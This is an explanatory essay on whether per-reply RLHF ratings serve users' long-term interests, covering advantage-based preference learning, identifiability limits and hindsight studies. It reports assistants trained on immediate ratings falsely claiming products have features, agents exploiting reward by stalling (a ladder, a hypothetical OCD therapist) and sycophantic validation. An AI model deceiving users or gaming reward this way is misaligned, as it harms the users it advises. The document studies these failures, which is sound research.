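Some labels may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. They found that the inconsistency in two sets of RLHF ratings was systematic, so it wouldn't average out. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

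Developers train the model on a one-step objective, which amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero. This is extreme impatience but not present bias, because present bias involves breaking earlier plans, and someone who gives later steps no weight makes no plans for them.

A one-step objective doesn't have to produce a short-sighted assistant either. In *MONA* (2025), a training method from Google DeepMind, the model maximizes only the score for its next action, but the judge considers what the action will lead to when scoring it. The method is meant to keep the model from learning multi-step schemes that people would fail to notice. It doesn't keep the model from learning to flatter a judge who likes flattery, because a flattering reply earns its reward in a single step.

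Developers who read A/B tests have commercial reasons to want people to use their products more. Anderson and colleagues write that product incentives reinforce the pull of short-term labels. A company that profits from a habit that harms its users would have a conflict of interest even if everyone involved discounted the future at a constant rate.

### A judge who looks ahead

If raters could predict a reply's consequences well enough, scoring one reply at a time would already take the future into account. In reinforcement learning, a score that counts everything that follows from a reply is called an action value, or Q-value.

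Let $x$ be the conversation so far, together with whatever matters about the user's situation, and let $y$ be a reply. As before, $u(x,y)$ is how well the user fares at this step. Let $x'$ be the situation when the user next writes. The optimal Q-function is

$$Q^*(x,y) = u(x,y) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(x')\big], \qquad V^*(x)=\max_{y} Q^*(x,y).$$

$Q^*(x,y)$ is the total value of giving reply $y$ now and the best possible replies from then on. $V^*(x)$ is the value of the situation if the assistant gives the best reply straight away. The advantage function is the difference between them:

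$$A^*(x,y) = Q^*(x,y) - V^*(x).$$

The best reply has an advantage of zero, and every worse reply has a negative advantage whose size is how much the user loses by getting it instead of the best reply.

An assistant that always picks the reply with the highest $Q^*$ achieves the best possible total over the whole interaction. The proof works backward from the last turn. Nothing follows that turn, so the reply with the highest score is the best one. At the turn before, each score includes the value of a best last turn, which the assistant will deliver, so the highest-scoring reply is again the best choice. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn.

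In the homework example, a finished answer adds 6 on the night and subtracts 8 at the exam, and a hint adds 1. On the first of the ten nights, an answer followed by nine hints has a $Q^*$ of $6-8+9=7$, and a hint followed by nine more has a $Q^*$ of 10. The advantages are $-3$ for the answer and 0 for the hint. On the last night the Q-values are $-2$ and 1, but the advantages are still $-3$ and 0. An assistant that picked the better-scored reply each night would give ten hints, the best possible outcome, even though each reply was judged separately.

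A rater comparing two replies to the same message doesn't need to know $V^*$, because it is the same for both and cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people already judge in roughly this way. Most work on learning from preferences assumes that people compare two clips of behavior by adding up the rewards within each. Knox and colleagues assume instead that people compare regret, which is how far each clip falls short of the best available behavior (the advantage with its sign reversed). In their example, an agent on a grid loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start on the same square and last two steps, so each has a total reward of −2. In one, the agent walks toward the goal and has a regret of 0. In the other, it walks away and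 has a regret of 4, two for the wasted steps and two for the walk back. People who added up rewards would be equally likely to choose either clip, while people who compared regret would tend to favor the one where the agent approaches the goal. The regret model fitted people's actual choices better in earlier work by several of the same researchers.

For chat assistants, this interpretation removes an arbitrary assumption. The developers of ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other assistants learned a reward function from comparisons of single replies and then treated each reply as a separate task, with $\gamma = 0$. Knox and colleagues call that choice unexplained, since a conversation has many turns and rewards are normally summed over all of them. Comparisons of single replies can't determine $\gamma$, because they include no later rewards to discount, yet changing $\gamma$ often changes which behavior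 is best.

If the learned scores are really advantages, the value of $\gamma$ applied to them no longer matters. The best reply in any situation scores 0, so the most an assistant can collect from any later point is also 0, and the long-run value of a reply is

$$A^*(x,y) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(x,y).$$

The assistant picks the same reply whatever $\gamma$ is. The developers' procedure doesn't change, but setting $\gamma$ to zero no longer means ignoring the future, because the scores already reflect it.

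The equivalence also works in reverse. Take any score $M(x,y)$ that a judge might give to single replies, however short-sighted, and define a reward

$$R(x,y,x') = M(x,y) - \gamma \max_{y'} M(x',y').$$

With $R$ in place of $u$, the optimal Q-function is $M$ itself, because the subtracted term cancels the value of the next step. Training on the long-run sum of $R$ therefore favors the same behavior as training on $M$ one reply at a time. If a judge ignores the exam and scores every finished answer 6 and every hint 1, the long-run training also produces ten finished answers. Using a longer sum takes the exam into account only if someone includes the exam in the scores.

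Some evidence suggests that people look ahead when they judge. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point to early experiments in which reward functions learned from human choices gave credit for future rewards. But these experiments used simple tasks with a visible, nearby goal. Knox and colleagues tested their own theory on small grids with simulated preferences. They did not test whether raters can foresee how a chatbot's reply will affect a user over a month.

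### Counting the future only once

Scores that already account for future consequences can cause serious errors if a developer sums them over many steps. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. One team trained an agent on a reward function learned from human feedback. The function gave credit for climbing because climbing leads to the key, so the agent went to the top rung and stayed there, collecting that credit indefinitely.

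Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this case to illustrate a general result. In their example, an agent can reach a valuable goal only rarely, and on the way there is a slightly unpleasant stepping stone where it can stay indefinitely. If the learned reward gives the stepping stone even a small share of credit for what it leads to, and the goal is valuable and rare enough, the agent collects the most reward by staying on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst possible behavior by the person's true preferences. They also prove that a standard method of learning rewards from comparisons can produce this mistake when people's choices take the future into account.

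Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients often practice resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If a reward function learned from good therapy sessions rewards each short success, a model that maximizes total reward could keep asking the patient to resist for only one minute, because a cured patient would leave and bring no more reward.

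Perfect advantages would avoid this trap, because the best step scores 0 and the agent can't gain by repeating it. But learned advantages contain errors. Knox and colleagues found that when they summed these scores over many steps, small errors could make an agent avoid finishing a task or rush to finish it. Picking the highest-scoring action at each step was simpler and often worked better. So a developer whose raters already look ahead has a good reason to keep training one reply at a time.

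### What the judge has to get right

Per-response judging is enough only if the judge forecasts a reply's consequences correctly, gives immediate effects no extra weight, and makes the right assumption about what the user and the assistant will do next. Many requests meet these conditions easily. Someone who asks for the South African president's name needs a correct name, which a rater can check without considering later effects, but homework help is harder to judge this way.

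Suppose a rater with no present bias compares the finished answer with the hint and wrongly expects the student to catch up on the material before the exam. The rater estimates the later harm at 2 instead of 8, so the answer scores $6-2=4$ and the hint scores 1. A rater who expects the student not to catch up gives the answer $6-8=-2$, which is below the hint's score. The optimistic rater chooses the finished answer, and so does the present-biased student, who knows the true harm but counts only half of it.

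A forecast that is accurate on average may still lead to the wrong label for some users. Suppose half of the people who send this message are students, and the other half are teachers preparing an answer key, who lose nothing by getting the answer. The average later loss is 4, so a rater who knows all this scores the answer $6-4=2$ and prefers it to the hint, which is right on average but wrong for every student. Better forecasting wouldn't help here, but the assistant could ask whether the user is a student or a teacher. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* points out that some of the context a judge needs emerges only after a user has acted on the reply.

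The rater's assumption about later replies can also change the label. Suppose that, over two nights, two hints are worth 4 in total, a hint followed by a finished answer is worth $-1$ because the student struggles for nothing, and a finished answer on the first night is worth 0 whatever happens on the second. A rater who assumes the best follow-up prefers a hint on the first night, by 4 to 0, but a rater who knows that the current assistant always gives the answer on the second night prefers a finished answer on the first, by 0 to $-1$.

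Labels based on the current assistant can lead to the right behavior, but it takes more than one round of labeling and training. If the student has already had a hint, raters will prefer a second hint, by 4 to $-1$. Once the developer has trained the assistant to give that second hint, new raters will also prefer a hint on the first night. But this works only if some of the conversations that raters see begin with a hint. If the current assistant never gives one on the first night, raters never judge what should follow it, and the labels for the first night don't change.

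A false belief can also make a developer misread what people want. Marklund and Van Roy imagine someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the map will reappear on the right, near the treasure. This person therefore prefers to see the robot go left. A learning algorithm that uses the real map, and is built on the assumption that the person knows it too, will infer that something on the left is desirable.

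Marklund and Van Roy propose modeling each choice as based on the sum of the rewards within a clip and the person's own estimate of what will follow. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this model recovers the person's goals even if the estimate is wrong. But this requires comparisons among clips of varying lengths. A choice between two single replies reflects only the total of the immediate reward and the expected future, so a developer can't separate what the rater wants from what the rater mistakenly expects.

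### Why choices don't reveal the cause

The homework example shows how little a label contains. Let $c$ be the later cost that a judge expects and $\beta$ the weight the judge gives it. The judge prefers the finished answer when

$$6 - \beta c > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \beta c < 5.$$

The label depends only on the product $\beta c$, so very different judges can produce the same one.

| Judge | $\beta$ | Expected later cost $c$ | Answer | Hint |
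|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with present bias who knows the cost | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Unbiased rater who expects the student to catch up halfway | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Unbiased rater who knows that half the senders are teachers | 1 | 4 on average | 2 | 1 |
| Unbiased rater who expects the student to catch up almost fully | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Unbiased rater who expects no catching up | 1 | 8 | −2 | 1 |

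Collecting more labels doesn't help, because under the Bradley–Terry model the judges in the top three rows would each still choose the answer 73 percent of the time.

Knowing the strength of the bias isn't enough either. Suppose a developer knows that $\beta$ is 0.5 and that the student values the answer at 2. The answer might bring a benefit of 6 tonight and a harm of 8 later, or a benefit of 2.5 and a harm of 1. By the student's long-run view, the answer would be worth $-2$ in the first case and 1.5 in the second. The hint is worth 1, so it would be better than the answer only in the first case.

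*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from what they do. In the paper's example, a person can buy a gym membership (worth $-1$), then exercise ($-16$), then enjoy the benefits ($30$). The person divides the value of anything $t$ steps away by $1+t$. At the start, the whole plan looks worthwhile because its value is $-1-8+10=1$. At the gym, exercising is worth $-16+15=-1$, so going home looks better. A naive planner buys the membership and goes home, while a sophisticated planner never buys it.

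They show that an observer who knows exactly how such a person discounts and has unlimited data on their behavior may still be unable to work out what would be best for them under steady discounting. Two different sets of preferences can produce the same behavior but call for different choices once the observer corrects for the bias. This holds in any task with a definite end in which the person's actions affect what happens next.

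Economists have found a similar limit in data on deadlines. People who put off a task are often more likely to finish it as the deadline approaches, which looks like present bias. But Heidhues and Strack (2021) prove in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* that any such pattern is compatible with any degree of present bias, including none, if the observer doesn't know how the task's costs and benefits vary from day to day.

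The problem is worse when an observer knows nothing about how a person turns wants into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that any behavior is then compatible with any preferences. A student who takes ten finished answers might want to learn but keep giving in, might want only finished answers, or might hate them and always act against their own wants. Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. The simplest explanations include one in which the student wants whatever they do, and one in which they always act against their wants is hardly more complicated. To rule these out, an observer has to assume something about what people want or how they err that the behavior doesn't show.

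Inferring preferences from behavior can work quite well under suitable assumptions. Evans and colleagues built a program that infers what simulated people like from the routes they walk to restaurants. Each simulated person has preferences among the restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, and some randomness in their choices. They either don't discount the future or discount it hyperbolically, with naive or sophisticated planning. For many combinations of these traits, the program uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each one is, given the routes.

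In one test, a simulated person ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a route that avoided temptation. The program estimated a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the café. A version without time-inconsistent planning inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is hard to distinguish from an even split, but it is far from what people would say if they only counted visits.

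Two further experiments show that how observers explain a choice depends on what they already know. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the walker knew which restaurants were open, and showed them earlier trips suggesting a preference for the café. These people rated explanations based on temptation highest. Two other groups, of 31 and 40 people, saw one trip each without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked those explanations above temptation. A label on a single reply usually comes with even less background. It doesn't show what the person had planned, what they believed, or whether they had tried to avoid the temptation.

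### When more use means less benefit

Developers who read A/B tests face the same problem on a larger scale. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. To rule out greed as the cause, the paper assumes that the platform wants only what is good for its users but can observe only their behavior.

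In their model, a user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos, and one of two systems decides whether to continue. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the current item. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability $p$, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise system 2, which is reflective, decides. System 2 gets an average value of $v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability $q$. Each item also takes time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere.

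A session therefore has two parts. The user first spends an average of $1/(1-q)$ items getting something out of it, and then an average of $p/(1-p)$ items carrying on after system 2 has had enough. Expected session length $T$ and expected net benefit $S$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},$$

provided that $S$ isn't negative. If it would be, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away.

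Suppose $v=2$ and $W=1$, and the platform tests two changes. One keeps the content interesting for longer, and the other only makes stopping harder.

| Version | $q$ | $p$ | Average session | Net benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 items | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 items | 8 |
| Harder to stop | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 items | 0 |

Both changes double the length of a session, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other eliminates it. The platform can't tell from session length alone which change it has made. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how hard it is to stop, the setting that maximizes use always leaves the user with no net benefit. If the platform makes stopping any harder, the user suddenly quits altogether, though its data show only steady improvement until then.

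If content that is harder to stop consuming is also more enjoyable, use and benefit can rise together up to a point, after which use keeps growing while benefit falls. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to the difference between potato chips and salad, since eating more salad is usually fine.

The sudden exit also depends on the user's self-knowledge. In this model, System 2 is a sophisticated planner and stays away once a visit is no longer worth it. A naive user who expected to stop on time would keep coming back even when visits left them worse off, so the developer would never get the warning that an exit provides.

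The model describes feeds, and a chatbot differs because the user usually has to type something to get the next reply. But a reply that ends by offering to do one more thing makes it easier to continue, so the same doubt applies to Meta's A/B tests of its AI characters.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform can learn more about its content from even a little extra data. In the homework example, one more question would distinguish two of the judges who gave the same label. If the developer asked which reply would be best tomorrow night, the present-biased student would choose the hint, while the rater who wrongly expects the student to catch up halfway would still choose the answer. Asking again after the exam would probably change both their minds, which would correct the label but not show which mistake caused it.

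## Immediate ratings compared with ratings given after the outcome

The critics' second premise is that people's judgments diverge systematically from what serves the user. The most direct test is to have people rate a conversation when it ends and again once they know how things turned out. Second ratings that are consistently lower, or lower for only one kind of reply, would support the premise.

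Few researchers have run this test on AI advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). They also explain why the error would be biased in one direction.

### How a reply can raise its own rating

Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to guess what will happen, and the advice itself influences the guess. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, including what they now believe, and let $s$ be the true state of the world, such as which televisions in a shop have which features. $EU(s,z)$ is how well the user can expect to do if the world is $s$ and they act on $z$. Liang and colleagues define two values:

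$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

The foresight value weights each state by how likely the user believes it is, $b(\cdot\mid z)$. The hindsight value instead uses probabilities $P$ from a source that the conversation can't affect. A reply can therefore raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better decision. It can raise the foresight value that way too, or just by making the user more optimistic.

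For example, a shopper might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the shop's three models has it. Buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1, buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. If the chatbot truthfully says that no model has 8K, the shopper leaves, expecting 0 and getting 0. If it says that the cheapest model has 8K, a trusting shopper buys it, expecting 1 and getting −1. The false claim therefore gets a higher rating than the truth at the end of the chat (1 against 0) but a lower one after delivery (−1 against 0).

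Making real people live with bad purchases would be slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate the outcome, which the judge sees before giving feedback. The simulation can be quite poor and still help. Suppose the simulator wrongly gives the television a 30 percent chance of having 8K. The false claim then earns an average of $0.3\times 1+0.7\times(-1)=-0.4$, which is still less than the 0 for telling the truth. Telling the truth earns more on average as long as the simulated chance is below one half.

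The chatbot also can't change that 30 percent, provided the simulator isn't given the conversation. A confident, charming falsehood gets no higher a rating than a clumsy one that leads to the same purchase. If the simulator wrongly used 70 percent, the false claim would be rewarded, but the error would stay the same however the chatbot worded the claim. Under immediate ratings, by contrast, the rater's error grows as the chatbot learns to encourage it.

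Unbiased guesses at the start of training are therefore not enough to protect the user. Training favors the replies that lead raters to make the most optimistic guesses, so the second premise can become true during training even if it was false at first.

### Training on each kind of rating

Liang and colleagues tested this in three settings, where a chatbot advised customers on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each customer had three options and one absolute requirement. The chatbot could see a table of each option's price and eight features, with some entries unspecified, but the customer had to ask about the features. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open language model, played the customer. It chose one option or none, and judged which of two businesses had given better service. The team collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training in each setting.

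In one version, the judge saw only the conversations. In another, called partial hindsight, it also saw whether the chosen option met the requirement. The team used these judgments to train two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, through both a reward model and DPO.

In all three settings, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered true utility. True utility is scored as in the television example, except that a suitable purchase scores less than 1 if a cheaper option would also have met the requirement. The results below are for Llama-2-7B trained with a reward model in the shopping setting. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

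| What the judge saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Conversations and outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Conversations and outcomes simulated by the assistant's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The small simulator was less accurate than the large one, but customers of the assistant trained with it still had a positive result on average. A company that looked only at satisfaction would have chosen the assistant in the top row, whose customers did much worse than if they had bought nothing.

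Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined the Llama-3 assistant's claims about the cheapest product. When the table did not specify whether the product had the feature a customer wanted, training on immediate ratings raised the share of replies claiming that it did from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The team also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them.

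The effects are probably larger than those in commercial assistants, because these models were trained on a single task, with satisfaction as the only goal and a judge who could not check any claim. Commercial developers combine several signals, some of which penalize false statements. But the change did carry over to other tasks. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a public benchmark, the original Llama-3 model averaged 0.44 accuracy. After training on shopping conversations, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the one trained with hindsight scored 0.50.

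### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

The training experiments used a language model as the judge, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each person received a shopping task with a requirement, such as buying a television with 8K resolution, and chose from a fixed set of questions to ask one of two versions of the Llama-3 chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing received no new information. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

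| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, so a developer comparing them in the usual way would have considered them equally good. After the outcome, the first chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the second's hardly changed.

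The researchers also found that immediate ratings tracked how well people had actually done when the chatbot was trained with hindsight, but they detected no relationship when it was trained on immediate ratings. Whether an immediate rating is informative depends partly on how the assistant was trained. A rating that works well for evaluating an honest assistant can become uninformative once developers train on it.

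This experiment is the clearest support for the second premise, but it covers a narrow kind of case. It hid the product's features from shoppers, who could not open a product page or ask anyone else. Participants were assigned their requirements and were not spending their own money. The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024. Some of the fall in ratings may also reflect annoyance at being misled, as well as the bad purchase itself.

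The shoppers made a forecasting error and showed no sign of present bias, which would have meant knowingly accepting a worse television for the pleasure of buying one today. They believed something false, and their first rating was reasonable given that belief. The whole study took about five minutes, so hardly any time passed between the two ratings and only the shoppers' information changed.

The missing information also existed when the chatbot replied, so a paid rater with access to the product table could have caught the false claims without waiting for the outcome. That would not work for the student with homework, because nobody can look up how much the student will have learned by the exam. The study also didn't include repeat customers. Someone who has bought one unsuitable television on a chatbot's advice may trust it less the next time, which would limit the damage.

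### Second thoughts in everyday use

For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension, BITE, and used it to collect people's repeated ratings of their own conversations. BITE detects when someone is talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, including travel, shopping and homework, and prompts them to rate the conversation afterward. If the user later opens an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows the original exchange and prompts them to rate it again.

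Eight people, mostly students, used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, most of them about homework. Of the 182, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how ratings on a five-point scale changed.

| Dimension | Revised up | Revised down | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
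| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

On every dimension, most revisions were unfavorable to the assistant. The critics would predict this pattern, but the statistical evidence is weak. Only the change in trust passed the usual threshold of .05, and a standard correction for testing five dimensions would require a p-value below .01. The p-values are also much higher than 71 independent conversations would give. If 29 independent ratings fell and none rose, chance would be very unlikely to explain it. The tests presumably compared people instead of conversations, and with eight people, one or two harsh raters could account for much of the pattern.

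In interviews, participants gave three kinds of reasons for changing their ratings. Some had tried the advice. One followed a chatbot's recipe, needed a YouTube video to make sense of it and found the meal disappointing, although BITE had not recorded that conversation. Others had checked the answer. One confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and raised the scores for relevance and accuracy. Others had thought about the exchange again. Answering the repeated surveys made one person notice how often the assistant affirmed whatever they said.

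BITE has more realistic tasks and delays than the shopping study, but it is harder to tell what caused the changes in ratings. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice or saw its result. The delay could also have weakened any present bias. No comparison group rated conversations a second time without a related event, so the effects of new information, elapsed time and being asked again can't be told apart. Gebreegziabher and colleagues say they can't separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias.

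### Larger studies of AI advice

Larger studies from 2025 and 2026 have followed people after they received AI advice or asked raters about long-term effects. None of the studies below had people rate the same advice before and after its outcome, but they help show when the two judgments might differ.

The UK AI Security Institute ran the largest of these studies, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60 percent of the control group, who had also received suggestions from the chatbot.

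Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups no longer differed, so neither measure showed a benefit from the advice over talking about hobbies. The immediate measure made the advice look worse than the later one did, which is the opposite of what critics of immediate ratings usually fear.

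The follow-up also shows why hindsight ratings need a comparison group. When Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the control group, where the advice concerned hobbies. Without that comparison, a developer might conclude that the advice worked. People who follow advice may be more motivated to change their lives, or more inclined to report that things are going well.

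In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days and answer questions after each session. Participants' perceptions of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated exposure, whether or not the chatbot had personal information about them. Each day's questions covered that day's experience, so participants did not go back and judge how earlier advice had turned out.

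A cheaper approach is to ask raters to think about the long run before the outcome is known. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had people experienced in giving advice rank replies to personal problems twice, once by what the person asking would want now and once by what would help that person make progress, even if it was less comforting.

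In the first study, 178 raters compared replies, including those from an ordinary assistant and three versions trained to imitate advice from Reddit. They ranked the replies by immediate preference and by longer-term help, and the two rankings largely agreed. Raters placed each imitation above the ordinary assistant 23 to 25 percent of the time for immediate preference and 25 to 26 percent for longer-term help. In the second study, 159 raters judged an assistant trained to choose between comforting, challenging and practical replies and to write them well. They rated it above the ordinary assistant for longer-term help but about equal for immediate preference. They also thought its replies were more likely to do harm.

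One explanation is that the imitations were often cynical or enabling, and raters could see that such replies wouldn't help the user now or later. The two rankings could differ more when both replies were competent and one was less comforting. If so, many ordinary comparisons would get the same label under either question, and changing the question would mainly affect replies that give up some comfort to help the user make progress.

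But both rankings are forecasts, and the same people made them together, which may have made the rankings agree more. The raters in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) answered a similar question, imagining that someone followed the advice consistently for the next few months. Such questions can lead raters to weigh the future more heavily, but they don't provide facts the raters lack, so they would not have helped the shopper who believed that the television had 8K.

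### When hindsight misleads

Knowing the outcome can also make a judgment worse. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that people judge a decision partly by how it turned out, even when luck decided the result. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a survey of more than 2,000 people that repeated one of their cases, in which a physician decides to go ahead with a heart operation that carries a small, stated risk of death. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, although the physician could not have known which would happen.

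Averaging over many users reduces the effect of luck, since good and bad luck tend to balance, but it doesn't give enough weight to rare, severe outcomes. Suppose 100 people with a mild symptom ask whether to see a doctor, and two of them have a serious illness. If the assistant tells them all not to bother, 98 save an afternoon and rate the advice 5 out of 5. The other two become gravely ill and rate it 1, the lowest possible score. The average is 4.92. If the assistant tells them all to go, 98 waste an afternoon and rate the advice 4, while two get treatment in time and rate it 5, for an average of 4.02. The dangerous advice scores higher even in hindsight, because a five-point scale can't show how much worse the two bad outcomes were than a wasted afternoon.

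Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was once it has happened, is a separate problem. A user who has learned that an answer was wrong may feel that the assistant should have known, and mark down a reply that was reasonable on the evidence available. Using language models as raters instead of people may not avoid this. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test for the same bias in models.

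People may also blame the wrong advice for a bad result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defense. In each game, players made up to seven decisions about where to send aircraft, and earlier decisions affected their later options. Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often failed to identify which decisions had caused the bad result, or blamed the wrong adviser. Users as well as developers therefore face the credit assignment problem that Anderson and colleagues describe.

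Some consequences arrive after any practical follow-up. Liang and colleagues prove that if a judge sees $N$ steps of the future, the comparison between two assistants can be off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible results at one step. The error shrinks quickly as $N$ grows, but it can start out very large. If each step is a day, daily results range from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the whole future is worth at most 100. A month of hindsight could then leave an error of up to 73, and a year of hindsight an error of up to 2.5. By this measure, BITE's 44 hours would capture very little of a slow effect on a person's skills or relationships.

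Users never learn about some other outcomes. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot had information showing that a \$950 model and a \$770 model both had them, but after training with partial hindsight, it mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, but couldn't tell from this that the other model would have saved them \$180. Liang and colleagues also tested a version called oracle hindsight, in which the judge gets full information about the options, but real customers rarely learn that much about the choices they didn't make.

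A later rating will also be as favorable as the first if the user never discovers that a belief is false. Sharma and colleagues add that the high approval they found for potentially disempowering conversations could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant. In that case, delaying the ratings would not lower them either.

Simulated hindsight works because the conversation can't influence the outcome that the judge sees. But when real users look back on months of advice, the assistant may have shaped what they noticed, what they now believe and what they count as a good result, so their later ratings can be inflated in the same way as their first ones.

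## Sycophancy: approval now against the user's interest later

Sycophancy fits the critics' argument better than most faults do because the user approves of the reply at once, while the harm comes later or goes unnoticed. A shopper whose chatbot was wrong about a television finds out when the box arrives, but someone whose chatbot confirmed a mistaken belief may enjoy the agreement and never find out.

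### Courtesy, agreement and comfort

Kind words and agreement are sycophantic when they go beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. Their presence alone is not enough to identify sycophancy, because users often deserve both.

Courtesy concerns how an assistant says something. "The second step has a mistake, but the rest of the proof is clear" is courteous, and a student who reads it knows what to fix. But a correction can be so gentle that the user misses it. Suppose someone asks whether a business plan is ready to show a bank, and the plan runs out of cash in its fourth month. The assistant praises five real strengths and adds that cash flow "might deserve another look". Every statement is true, but the user may go to the bank with the plan unchanged. The reply is sycophantic because it leaves the user with a better opinion of the plan than the facts support.

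An assistant that agrees with a correct claim is being accurate, but it is harder to say how far it should yield when it can't check who is right. Suppose it is 90 percent sure of a drug's maximum dose, and a user who claims to be a pharmacist objects. If pharmacists object to 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, Bayes' rule lowers the assistant's confidence to about 53 percent. The assistant should say it is now unsure and suggest a source to check. Apologizing and adopting the user's figure would be sycophantic, but insisting on the original answer would also be a mistake.

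An assistant can offer emotional support by responding to how people feel, without endorsing what they did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, point out that a reply can contradict people and still flatter them. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you", it validates the user by rejecting their claim. The researchers use the term "social sycophancy" for affirming a person's actions, views or self-image in this way.

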